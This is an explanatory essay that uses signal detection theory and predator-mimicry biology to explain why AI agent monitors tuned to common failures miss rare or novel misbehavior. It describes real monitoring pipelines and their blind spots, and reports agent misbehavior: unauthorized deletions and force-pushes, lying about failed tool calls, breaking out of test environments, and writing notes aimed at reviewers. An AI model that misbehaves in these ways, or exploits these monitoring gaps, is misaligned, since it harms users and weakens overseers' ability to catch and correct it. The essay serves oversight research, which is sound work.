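# Why monitors tuned to common failures can miss rare misbehavior by AI agents

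## Monitors, misses and the different meanings of "rare"

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages, often for long stretches with nobody watching. Agents sometimes misbehave by deleting things without permission, telling a user that a failed task succeeded, or cheating on the test meant to check their work. Companies therefore run monitors, systems that read an agent's actions, outputs or written reasoning and flag suspected misbehavior. People then review some of what the monitors flag. Developers build and adjust these monitors using the failures they already know about, which are mostly common ones, so the monitors may miss rare ones.

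Biologists have long studied a similar problem. Predators often avoid a harmless animal that mimics a harmful species and is rare compared with it, because attacking anything that looks like that species usually ends badly. The problem is comparable for a monitor when a misbehaving agent looks much like the well-behaved agents that vastly outnumber it, so monitors may miss misbehavior under the same conditions that lead predators to hold back.

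### How monitors work in 2026

A monitor evaluates transcripts, each of which records one agent run or conversation. Some monitors work while the agent is running and can stop an action before it happens. Others read the transcript afterwards, or "offline", when someone may still be able to undo the damage. Most real systems mix several techniques.

The simplest monitors are fixed rules, which allow or block every action that matches a pattern. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, rules let the agent read files and search text with no further check, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They also allow edits inside the user's project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Rules take almost no computing power to run, but they cover only the patterns somebody thought to write down.

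A guard model is a language model that developers train further on examples labelled safe and unsafe. *AgentDoG* (2026) is a guard model for agents. Its developers trained existing models of four to eight billion parameters to predict a safety label from the record of a whole agent run. In their accompanying benchmark, a run counts as unsafe if unsafe behavior appears at any point. What a guard model labels unsafe depends heavily on its training examples, which cover some kinds of failure more than others. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guard models and their benchmarks mostly check for forbidden actions, such as sending a secret key to an outside service. An agent can also fail by leaving out something it was obliged to do.

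Developers can also skip the special training and give a general-purpose language model written instructions, the agent's task and the transcript, then ask for a verdict. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, call this the most straightforward and widely adopted approach. They tested one version that asks for a bare yes or no and another that also makes the monitor quote evidence for any misbehavior it reports. Developers can change what a prompted monitor looks for by editing a paragraph of instructions. However, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service.

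Their alternative, which needs less computation, is a probe, a classifier on the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. The monitored model produces the activations anyway, so the only added computation is running the probe, a small program that turns them into a suspicion score. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also describe a cascade with two cut-offs. Cases that score below the lower cut-off pass, cases that score above the upper one count as harmful, and only the uncertain cases in between go to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases onward gave fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. Google has put such probes into Gemini, its main AI model, but they are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, not agents that misbehave on their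 own. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) has the same target, and treats a model that tries to evade its monitor as a separate question.

Anomaly detectors flag whatever differs from past data, without judging whether it is harmful. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) contrast guard models with anomaly detectors using two questions: "is this safe?" for the guard model and "is this something I've seen before?" for the anomaly detector. One detector they tested uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Another uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the training data, adjusted for how much the training data vary in each direction. Because many unusual things are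 harmless, the researchers included harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili to measure how often detectors flag such text. Anomaly detection is also common in computer security, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists it among the controls on the company's infrastructure logs.

Human reviewers back up all of these, and there are never enough of them. The same February report describes a prompted monitor that read employees' Claude Code sessions and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common types of false alarm and also powered the tool that summarized the remaining flags. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

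Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the next version of that system. Two prompted monitors, both running on the older model Claude Opus 4.6, read agent transcripts offline. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and flags 1.2% of the traffic it reads. The other also reads the prompts, and it flags about 1%. A second stage discards 95% of what the prompt-reading monitor flags and picks out the most worrying actions. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week.

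A transcript can be dropped at any of these steps. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first-stage monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on a short list of high-risk scenarios. Anthropic also regularly updates the second-stage filters without testing how many real cases the changes cause them to miss. The first monitor's detection rate is therefore only an upper limit on the share of incidents that people will see.

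Claude Code's auto mode is a blocking monitor. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If the fixed rules do not settle whether to allow an action, it goes to a prompted classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that a persuasive excuse cannot influence the decision. A fast first stage answers yes or no under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". Any action it flags goes to a slower second stage that reasons before deciding.

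Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, hidden instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of the model's own. It tuned the classifier to the first two because those are the failures it has examples of. Anthropic argues that the defense applies whatever the cause, since the classifier evaluates the action, not the motive. That is plausible when an unfamiliar motive leads to a familiar dangerous command, but less obviously true when the action is new.

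Developers often build new monitors in response to new failures. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

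### Scoring a monitor

Every verdict on a transcript has one of four outcomes.

| | The agent misbehaved | The agent behaved well |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the transcript | Catch | False alarm |
| Monitor passes the transcript | Miss | Correct pass |

Recall is the share of misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags, or catches divided by catches plus misses. The miss rate is one minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags, or false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct passes. Yang and colleagues define the miss rate and the false alarm rate this way. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain misbehavior, or catches divided by catches plus false alarms.

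Recall and the false alarm rate are each calculated from a single column of the table. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on how many transcripts of each kind there are. A monitor can therefore have excellent recall and poor precision.

Most monitors produce a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor acts. Feng and colleagues illustrate one method, which sets the threshold so that only 1% of a set of ordinary safe conversations score above it. Kramár and colleagues instead minimized a weighted sum of the rates of misses and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. Lowering a threshold catches more misbehavior but raises more false alarms. A prompted monitor that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but instructing it to err on the side of blocking has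 much the same effect as lowering one.

Discriminability is how far apart the scores of harmful and benign cases lie, whatever the threshold. Its usual measure is d' ("d-prime"). If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, d' is the distance between the two peaks divided by the standard deviation. One can also compute it from the error rates:

d' = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d' of zero means that the monitor does no better than guessing, and moving the threshold cannot change it.

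In auto mode's published figures, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Much of that change looks like a stricter threshold for blocking. But under the bell-curve assumption, d' also rises from about 2.9 to about 3.6, so the second stage's slower reasoning seems to separate good actions from bad ones better. The estimate is rough because the overeager set contained only 52 actions.

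Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set could not include an action that nobody noticed. The 17% is therefore a miss rate only for failures that people found by other means. The same limit applies to any recall figure that a company computes from its own incident log.

### Three things "rare" can mean

People who worry about rare misbehavior may have any of three situations in mind.

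The first is a low base rate, meaning that misbehavior appears in a small share of all transcripts. In its February report, Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6 "sometimes, but very rarely" did things such as trying to force-push to the main branch of a code repository, which can overwrite colleagues' work. This is an ordinary failure that auto mode's default rules cover.

An uncommon kind of misbehavior is one that makes up a small share of all misbehavior but appears in the monitor's training data. Auto mode's rules also forbid agents from disabling logging. Suppose one failure in fifty is of this type and most of the others are careless deletions. The monitor's developers know about disabled logs and may have a few examples, but the monitor could miss most of these cases and still have high overall recall, because deletions make up most of the failures.

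Other kinds of misbehavior are novel, meaning they are absent from the data developers used to train or tune the monitor. Feng and colleagues built a clear example. In their training data, every function call (a request from the model to an outside tool) succeeds, and the label is always "safe". In the test data, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned that conversations with function calls are safe, so it fails to flag the lie.

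A failure can be new to a monitor and still be frequent. If a company connects its agent to an unreliable calendar service and the agent conceals every failed booking, this new behavior may be the company's most frequent failure by the end of the first day. Something similar happened during the training of Mythos Preview. Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer, and discarded three days of training to remove that habit and another. Anthropic gives no count, but the habit appeared on unrelated tasks, so it was hardly a one-off. Force-pushing, by contrast, is a familiar failure that seldom occurs.

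Whether a failure is novel also depends on the monitor. A lie about a failed call may be new to one guard model but familiar to another whose developers collected examples of it. Even for a single monitor, novelty can be unclear, because the underlying language model's general training included text about all sorts of deception. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a guard model learns which behaviors to treat as harmful mainly from its later, labelled training, so leaving a failure out of those labels is a fair way to simulate a novel one.

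The distinction matters because different kinds of rarity can cause misses in different ways. A low base rate does not by itself change any transcript's score, though it may give a company reason to raise the threshold. Novelty can change the scores, because the monitor may score a new kind of failure as benign. In that case, d' for that kind is low, and a threshold that works well for other failures catches little of it. The same can happen with an uncommon kind of failure if the monitor learned too little from the few examples of it.

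### A running example

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a day and misbehave in 100 of them, a base rate of one in 10,000. In 90 of those 100, the agents misbehave in one familiar way, such as deleting files that the user never mentioned. In the other 10, they misbehave in novel ways. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic. If the monitor misses one of the 10, the reason could be that such cases are few or that they are new to the monitor.

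## Why predators leave rare mimics alone

A bird that avoids an edible fly because it might be a wasp misses a meal, much as a monitor misses a misbehaving agent. Biologists have worked out when a predator should accept such misses, and have tested the answer on starlings, great tits, wild mammals and people. In most of this work, the mimics are few in number but not new to the predators, which have usually met both the fly and the wasp before.

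Batesian mimicry is named after Henry Bates, who wrote about Amazonian butterflies in 1862. In one example, a harmless hoverfly (the mimic) has black and yellow stripes like a wasp's. Biologists call the wasp the "model", a term unrelated to language models. The predator is a bird that would eat the hoverfly but does better to avoid the wasp.

The bird gets a benefit b from eating a hoverfly and suffers a harm c from attacking a wasp. The harm might be a sting or a foul taste, or the predator's death if the imitated species is a venomous snake. If the bird leaves either insect alone, it gains and loses nothing.

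### The decision rule

*Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory* (Smyth, Pearce and Oaten, 1975) analyzes the bird's problem using signal detection theory, which also defines a monitor's threshold and d'. Suppose the bird sees an insect with appearance x, such as a score for how wasp-like it looks. Let f_mimic(x) be how common that appearance is among mimics, and f_imitated(x) how common it is among the imitated species. Let q_mimic and q_imitated be the shares of the two species among the insects the bird meets.

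Mimics that look like x turn up in proportion to q_mimic × f_mimic(x), and each is worth b to a bird that attacks. Members of the imitated species that look like x turn up in proportion to q_imitated × f_imitated(x), and each costs c. Attacking insects that look like x therefore pays, on average, when

q_mimic × f_mimic(x) × b > q_imitated × f_imitated(x) × c

Rearranging gives the rule:

f_mimic(x) / f_imitated(x) > (q_imitated × c) / (q_mimic × b)

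The left side measures how strongly this insect's appearance points to a mimic. The right side is the threshold that the evidence must exceed, and it depends only on the insects' numbers and the payoffs. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general version in which each of the four possible outcomes has its own value. There, b is the value of eating a mimic minus the value of leaving it, and c is the value of leaving the imitated species minus the value of attacking it.

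As mimics become rarer, the bird needs stronger evidence before it should attack. If b equals c and the two species are equally common, the bird should attack anything whose appearance is more typical of a mimic than of a wasp. When mimics are 10% of the total, the appearance has to be 9 times as typical of a mimic as of a wasp. At 1%, it has to be 99 times as typical.

Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey* ("aposematic" prey advertise their defenses, usually with bright colors), illustrates the effect with two bell curves two standard deviations apart (d' = 2) and with b equal to c. With these figures, a predator should attack about 94% of the palatable prey and 33% of the harmful prey when a quarter of all prey are harmful. When three quarters are harmful, it should attack about 67% of the palatable prey and 6% of the harmful prey.

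The same calculation works for other mixtures and for better or worse mimics. The table gives the share of mimics that a predator attacks if it follows the rule, again with b equal to c.

| Mimics as a share of the two species | Close mimic (d' = 1) | Fair mimic (d' = 2) | Crude mimic (d' = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |
| 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 4% | 46% | 93% |
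| 1% | under 0.01% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | practically none | 0.02% | 38% |

Within each column, the predator's eyesight stays the same and only its threshold changes. The appearance of an average fair mimic is about 7 times as common among mimics as among wasps, so the bird has real evidence that the insect is edible. But when mimics are 1% of the total, wasps outnumber them 99 to 1, so there is only a 7% chance that the insect is a mimic, and the bird should leave it alone.

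Rarity protects a crude mimic much less than a close one. A predator should still attack a crude mimic four times out of five when it is 1% of the total, whereas a close mimic gets most of its protection by the time it has fallen to 10%. In the signal detection model in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry* (Sherratt, 2002), natural selection does little to improve a resemblance beyond a certain level if the mimic is relatively rare or not very rewarding to eat, or if the imitated species is harmful to attack.

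If the two species look identical, f_mimic(x) equals f_imitated(x) for every x, and the left side of the rule is always 1. The bird can't tell them apart, so it should attack everything if mimics make up more than c / (b + c) of the total, and nothing if they make up less. That threshold is half if b equals c, and 80% if a sting is four times as bad as a meal is good. The exact proportion of mimics should make no difference on either side of the threshold.

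### Tests with captive birds and people

In *Experimental studies of mimicry IV* (1960), Brower came close to testing this all-or-nothing case by offering starlings bitter and palatable mealworms that looked alike. When the palatable mimics made up 10%, 30% or 60% of the mealworms, the starlings rejected about 80% of the mimics. When mimics made up 90%, the starlings rejected only 17% of them. The rule predicts roughly this pattern for identical prey. If the birds were following the rule, they switched from rejecting the mealworms to eating them when the share of mimics was somewhere between 60% and 90%. That would make a bitter mealworm between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as a palatable one was good. Brower tested no mixture in between, so the rejection rate may have dropped all at once or more gradually.

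The rule does not explain why the starlings ate a fifth of the mimics even when nearly all such mealworms were bitter. Dill (1975), in *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry*, suggests that predators keep sampling, with a probability that depends on the odds of a bad meal and on what else there is to eat. Dill tested this on a blindfolded person who tapped a finger across a table to find paper discs. Sandpaper discs stood for both the mimic and the species it imitated, and smooth cardboard discs stood for other prey. When the subject picked up a disc that stood for the imitated species, a tube delivered a milliliter of vinegar into the subject's mouth. An unpleasant tone represented hunger and grew louder until the subject "ate" something.

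When mimics made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the sandpaper discs, the subject picked up 15%, 19%, 22%, 46% and 57% of those encountered, respectively. Sampling changed little between 10% and 50% mimics, then doubled between 50% and 70%. It never reached zero or 100%, though the discs felt identical. The subject was told to keep the tone quiet while avoiding "too many" doses of vinegar, which left room to choose a balance between the two. Dill fitted a smooth curve to the five values, but one person's choices can't show whether the jump between 50% and 70% was real. In a simulation based on that curve, mimicry still gave some protection when mimics made up 96% of the look-alikes.

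Most mimics, however, differ visibly from the species they imitate, and a predator can use the differences to tell them apart. In *Imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström (1997) gave great tits imperfect mimics one at a time and in random order, as a bird would meet them in the wild. Both the mimics and the prey they imitated survived better when there were fewer mimics, and the mimics gained most when the imitated prey outnumbered them. These results agree with the direction of the rule but don't show whether protection rose steadily or leveled off.

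The same experiment varied the cost c by making the imitated prey mildly or strongly distasteful. Stronger distaste protected the imitated prey. Its effect on mimics was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, according to *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (Pike and Burman, 2023). Pike and Burman suspected that a bitter taste was too mild a penalty, so they used electric shocks.

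The study's 30 participants each judged 30 patterns of blue and yellow pixels, scoring a point for "attacking" a mimic. If they attacked the imitated pattern, they lost a point and received either a mild shock or a harmless vibration from a wristband. Each pixel in the imitated patterns was equally likely to be blue or yellow, while the mimics ranged from near-perfect copies to patterns that were plainly too blue or too yellow. When the penalty was a shock rather than a vibration, the mimics that escaped attack were on average about six percentage points further from an even mix. Participants facing shocks also took longer to attack the better mimics. A higher c therefore protected poorer copies, as the rule predicts, although the study did not vary how common the mimics were.

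### Tests in the wild

Field experiments use wild predators instead of caged ones, which makes them more realistic but harder to interpret. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009), in *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry*, set out 780 clay snakes in the southeastern United States. The harmless scarlet kingsnake there resembles the eastern coral snake, whose venom kills most predators. In museum records, the ratio of coral snakes to kingsnakes is about six times higher in Florida than in North Carolina.

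Kikuchi and Pfennig set out clay snakes at 26 sites, tying them to nails in groups of three. One had a milksnake's drab, camouflaging blotches, one had a kingsnake's bright rings, and one had a pattern halfway between. After 30 to 36 days, they checked the 748 usable replicas for tooth and beak marks and found that predators had attacked 104. In Florida, predators attacked the halfway pattern no more often than the other two, but in North Carolina, where coral snakes are scarcer, they attacked it more often (p = 0.05). The rule predicts this wider protection in Florida. A halfway pattern is fairly strong evidence that a snake is harmless, so a predator will leave it alone only if it needs even stronger evidence before attacking.

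The North Carolina result is only just statistically significant, but the experiment raises a useful question about how predators come to follow the rule. Few animals have the chance to learn from a coral snake's bite, and many potential predators avoid its colors from birth, so natural selection on earlier generations may have set their threshold. Kikuchi and Pfennig's later review, *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (2013), compared eleven explanations for why so many mimics are inaccurate. It found most support for this kind of relaxed selection, in which predators spare poor copies because attacking is too risky, but warned that biologists had studied only a few cases thoroughly.

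Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, compared a mimic more directly with the species it imitates. They made paper copies, with clay bodies, of the butterfly *Adelpha iphiclus*, which is probably toxic, and of its mimic *Adelpha serpa*, which probably is not. The two look the same except for a slight difference in the white of their wings. The researchers put out 500 copies of each species at a site in Costa Rica and 500 of each in Ecuador, left them for four days, and counted the beak marks in the clay.

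| | Costa Rica | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded adults of the imitated species per mimic | 1.6 | 84 |
| Attacks on copies of the imitated species | 30 | 10 |
| Attacks on copies of the mimic | 56 | 9 |

Birds in Costa Rica attacked the mimic nearly twice as often as its model, so they could evidently tell the two apart. Birds in Ecuador treated them alike. Finkbeiner and colleagues conclude that the mimic is protected where it is rare but not where it is common.

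The conclusion about Ecuador rests on 19 attacks. If birds there had shared the Costa Rican preference, chance would have produced a split at least this favorable to the mimic about one time in twelve. The figure of 84 is also uncertain because it comes mostly from bait traps, which seldom attract the mimic anywhere, though catches by hand were also lopsided, at 15 to none. Nobody had tested whether the adult butterflies are toxic. Birds attacked paper butterflies of all types less than a third as often in Ecuador as in Costa Rica, perhaps because there were fewer birds or they had more other food.

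The Costa Rican half is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with Brower's starling results. Mimics were about 38% of the recorded butterflies, well below the 60% at which the starlings still avoided them. The difference in wing color probably explains part of the gap. Brower's birds had no visible difference to guide them, whereas the rule allows protection to fail at a much lower proportion of mimics when they are visibly imperfect. Timing may also matter. In the three months before the Costa Rican experiment, observers recorded 12 mimics and only one member of the imitated species, so local birds' recent experience was quite unlike the 18-month average.

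How protection changes with a mimic's rarity therefore depends on how good the mimic is. If predators cannot tell it from the model, protection should hold steady as mimics become more common and then drop sharply, much as it did in Brower's results. An imperfect mimic should gain protection gradually as it becomes rarer, over several orders of magnitude if it is crude. No experiment has tracked that gradual gain very far. The captive tests went no lower than 10% mimics, and Ecuador's mimics were roughly one in 85, so predictions for a rate such as one in 10,000 are extrapolated from the theory.

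### Whether predators can tell the difference

A predator might leave a mimic alone because it cannot tell it from the harmful species it resembles, or because it can but does not think the meal is worth the risk. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, distinguished between these explanations by making mimics better than any in nature. They scanned real flies and a common wasp, blended the scans in steps of 25%, and printed the results in full color. Wild great tits in a Cambridge wood learned to open small dishes with a printed insect on the lid. Dishes with a fly held a mealworm, and those with the wasp were empty.

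When the blends appeared with mealworms inside, the birds first chose those that looked least like a wasp. After about ten days, they learned to open every type of blend before the wasps, including those that were three-quarters wasp. To human eyes, the best of these looked far more like the wasp than any living hoverfly does. The birds lost only a little time when they made a mistake, because nothing stung them.

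The tits' success suggests that when a bird in the wild avoids a mediocre mimic, it usually does so because its threshold for attacking is strict, not because its d' is low. But in a second experiment with more wasp-like insects on the lids, the birds became less choosy over the first ten days, even though some of the insects were the same as before. Taylor and colleagues think the birds made less effort because the task had become harder. Some invertebrate predators, especially crab spiders and mantises, had more trouble than the tits telling the insects apart.

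### Tasting before eating

Real predators also have an option that the basic rule leaves out. They can take a cautious bite and then decide. Suppose the two kinds of prey look identical, and that a taste costs t but reveals which is which. A bird that tastes everything and eats only the mimics gains q_mimic × b − t per prey. Compared with the better of the two blind policies, attacking everything or nothing, tasting adds

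the smaller of (q_mimic × b) and (q_imitated × c), minus t

Tasting should help a bird most when mimics are common enough that it is unsure whether to attack, and the benefit shrinks toward zero when nearly all the prey are of one kind. A monitoring cascade similarly uses its expensive second check on uncertain cases. When mimics are rare, the bird leaves them alone without tasting them first.

*Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this with 4,800 mealworms in twelve parks, six in Nanning in southern China and six in Kyoto. The researchers injected the imitated prey with bitter quinine and the mimics with water, and pinned the same colored plastic square to both as a warning signal. Mimics made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the prey with this signal, depending on the park. The researchers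 counted a mealworm as rejected by taste if a bird had punctured, beheaded or partly eaten it and then left it.

In both cities, birds rejected the most prey at 40% and 60% mimics. Strategic tasting could produce this peak, but a rejection requires an attack and, usually, a bitter mealworm, so the peak could also come from birds that attacked more as mimics became common and simply dropped whatever tasted bad. The share of attacked prey that the birds rejected is a better measure. In Kyoto this share also peaked in the middle. In Nanning it fell from its highest value with no mimics to zero with only mimics, as expected if the birds were just dropping bitter prey.

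Even the Kyoto peak is uncertain. Each mixture was tested in only one park per city, so unusually fussy birds in one park could be mistaken for an effect of frequency. Rejections of the control mealworms, none of which was bitter, also differed significantly between Kyoto's parks. Birds clearly taste and reject suspect prey, but the evidence that they taste most when they are most unsure is weaker than the agreement between the two cities suggests.

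### Conditions that change the rule

The rule treats b as fixed, but a meal is worth less to a predator that can easily find another. Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004), in *The Effect of Alternative Prey on the Dynamics of Imperfect Batesian and Müllerian Mimicries*, found that birds ate imperfect mimics when other prey were scarce and largely spared them when other prey were plentiful. Plentiful food lowers b, which raises the threshold for attacking.

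Over longer periods the effect can reverse. In *The Effect of Predator Population Dynamics on Batesian Mimicry Complexes*, Kikuchi, Barfield and colleagues (2022) used a mathematical model in which the numbers of predators and alternative prey could change. More alternative prey fed more predators, so mimics could end up worse off even if each predator was choosier. A rule for single encounters is therefore not enough to predict how many mimics survive.

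It is also unclear whether a mimic's protection depends on its rarity relative to the species it imitates. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (2008) reports a simulation in which protection depended on the absolute density of the imitated species, not on its ratio to mimics. The paper notes that earlier experiments usually held the total number of prey constant, so adding mimics meant removing imitated prey, and the ratio and the density changed together. Dill's second experiment with the sandpaper discs avoided that problem by keeping 50 imitated discs on the table and varying only the number of mimics, from 10 to 150. The ratio did matter for the one subject in that experiment. A formula based on it predicted the catch well in four of the five conditions and failed in the fifth, where the subject complained of being confused by 250 discs.

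Trimmer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the rule describes a single decision, while animals make thousands. They modeled an animal that must choose, at each step, between feeding and fleeing from a possible predator. It loses a unit of energy each step, gains two by feeding, and needs ten to reproduce. The standard theory implies that the animal should flee more readily as predators become more common, but in the model it should flee less readily. An animal that flees is hungrier at the next step and faces the same danger again, so it cannot keep fleeing at every sign of a predator.

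This reversal disappears if fleeing does not use up the animal's reserves, and it weakens or disappears if the danger is likely to pass soon, since the animal can then wait. Similarly, a bird among wasps and hoverflies may take more risks when wasps are common if refusing an insect that might be a wasp leaves it hungrier with no better prospects.

Something similar happens when the imitated species is harmless but a poor meal. A predator that attacks it mainly loses time it could have spent finding better food. When poor meals become very common, better food is harder to find, so the predator should become less selective and attack more of everything. The classic prediction is most reliable when the imitated species does real harm to predators.

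Abundance may also affect what a predator perceives. In the basic rule, the curves f_mimic and f_imitated stay fixed while the threshold moves between them. Sun and Ke's *Predator decision-making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems* presents a mathematical model in which the relative numbers of the two species also change how similar they seem to the predator. Predators in this model attacked crude mimics less than they otherwise would, which helped keep the populations stable. If real predators work this way, rarity would affect d' as well as the threshold, but the result comes from theory, not from observations of animals.

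### Mimics that do harm

In aggressive mimicry, a predator or parasite copies a species that its victim finds harmless or attractive, and so gets close enough to attack. A well-known example on coral reefs is the bluestriped fangblenny, which looks like a young cleaner wrasse. Cleaner wrasses are small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, so the larger fish let them approach. The fangblenny instead tears off the larger fish's flesh and scales.

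The rule carries over with the payoffs exchanged. A fish now gains b by admitting a real cleaner and loses c by admitting a fangblenny. It should let a visitor approach when

f_cleaner(x) / f_fangblenny(x) > (q_fangblenny × c) / (q_cleaner × b)

Suppose one visitor in a hundred is a fangblenny and a bite is ten times as bad as a cleaning is good. The fish should then turn a visitor away only if its appearance is at least about ten times as typical of a fangblenny as of a cleaner. If only one visitor in a thousand were a fangblenny, that threshold would rise to about a hundred times. Rarity helps the fangblenny because its victims need more evidence before they flee, just as it protects the harmless hoverfly because the bird needs more evidence before it attacks. Rarity helps a misbehaving agent among many well-behaved ones in the same way as it helps the fangblenny.

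Cheney and Côté (2005), in *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, studied natural reefs and found that fangblennies' attacks succeeded more often where fangblennies were rarer relative to cleaner wrasses. This is the predicted pattern, although reefs with few fangblennies may also differ in other ways.

Fangblennies also did better on reefs with more potential victims, regardless of the ratio of fangblennies to cleaners. Cheney and Côté suggest that when there are many victims, each one rarely meets a fangblenny and has little chance to learn to recognize one. The rule only works if a fish has some idea of both f_cleaner(x) and f_fangblenny(x). A victim that has never met a fangblenny may let one approach because it does not know that such a fish exists, and changing its threshold would not help much.

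## Does the predator's rule apply to AI monitors?

Each part of the predator's problem has a counterpart in the monitor's.

| Predator | Monitor |
|---|---|
| Attacks an insect | Flags a transcript |
| Edible mimic | Misbehaving transcript |
| Harmful species that the mimic resembles | Benign transcript |
| Bite of toxic prey | False alarm |
| Mimic left alone | Miss |

Let p be the base rate, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. The bird's rule then says that a monitor should flag a transcript with appearance x when

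f_misbehaving(x) / f_benign(x) > ((1 − p) × C_false) / (p × C_miss)

The payoffs are the weakest part of the analogy. A bird that overlooks a mimic loses a meal and can look for another, but a monitor that overlooks a misbehaving agent may let it delete a production database. That makes a monitor more like the reef fish that has to watch for fangblennies. The formula covers both animals because it depends only on the ratio between the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm. Rare mimics and painful stings both give a bird among wasps reason to hold back, whereas for a monitor the rarity of misbehavior raises the threshold and the harm from a miss lowers it.

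The rule also works whether or not the agent means to deceive. A hoverfly doesn't plan to look like a wasp, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may be trying to finish its task. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, also defines deception by its effects, regardless of intent, and bases this definition on research into animal signals.

### The argument and its premises

The case for thinking that monitors share the predator's weakness goes like this:

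1. Misbehavior overlaps with benign work in appearance.
2. False alarms are costly.
3. The threshold responds to the base rate, rising as misbehavior becomes rarer.
4. Therefore, the rarer misbehavior is, the larger the share of it that monitors miss.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. Without overlap, a strict threshold would miss nothing. If false alarms had no downside, the monitor could flag everything. If the threshold stayed fixed, the miss rate would not change.

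Suppose all three hold, the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width with d' = 2, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. A monitor that uses the rule then performs as follows.

| Base rate | Share of misbehavior missed | Share of benign transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 1 in 100 million |

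In the running example, with 100 misbehaving transcripts among a million each day, this monitor would catch about one case every two months. A better monitor, with a d' of 3.6 (the rough estimate for Claude Code's auto mode), would still miss about 78% of cases at the same base rate of 1 in 10,000.

It is hard to defend treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, though. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, that weighting cancels out the rarity of misbehavior, and the miss rate when 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains misbehavior returns to 16%. But the monitor then flags about 16% of benign transcripts, or roughly 159,000 a day in the running example.

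A third monitor has a threshold fixed to flag 1% of benign transcripts, whatever the base rate. With d' = 2, it misses about 63% of misbehavior whether the base rate is 50% or 1 in 10,000, so rarity doesn't cause its high miss rate. Whether real monitors have the predator's weakness in this form therefore depends largely on how people set their thresholds.

### Overlap with ordinary work

The overlap premise is the best supported. Anthropic describes overeager actions as hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving taken past what the user authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had recognized the dangerous part, such as a force-push or a deletion, but mistook something the user had said for permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, but the same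 force-push would be fine if the user had asked for it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures the overlap for agents that an attacker has taken over. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, one detector flagged 11.8% of benign runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", benign runs chosen because they resemble attacks. If the detector does catch 80% of attacks, its d' is about 2.0 against ordinary benign runs and about 1.1 against hard negatives. A d' of 2 is therefore realistic for at least some monitors, but it may be too high where ordinary work involves many risky-looking commands.

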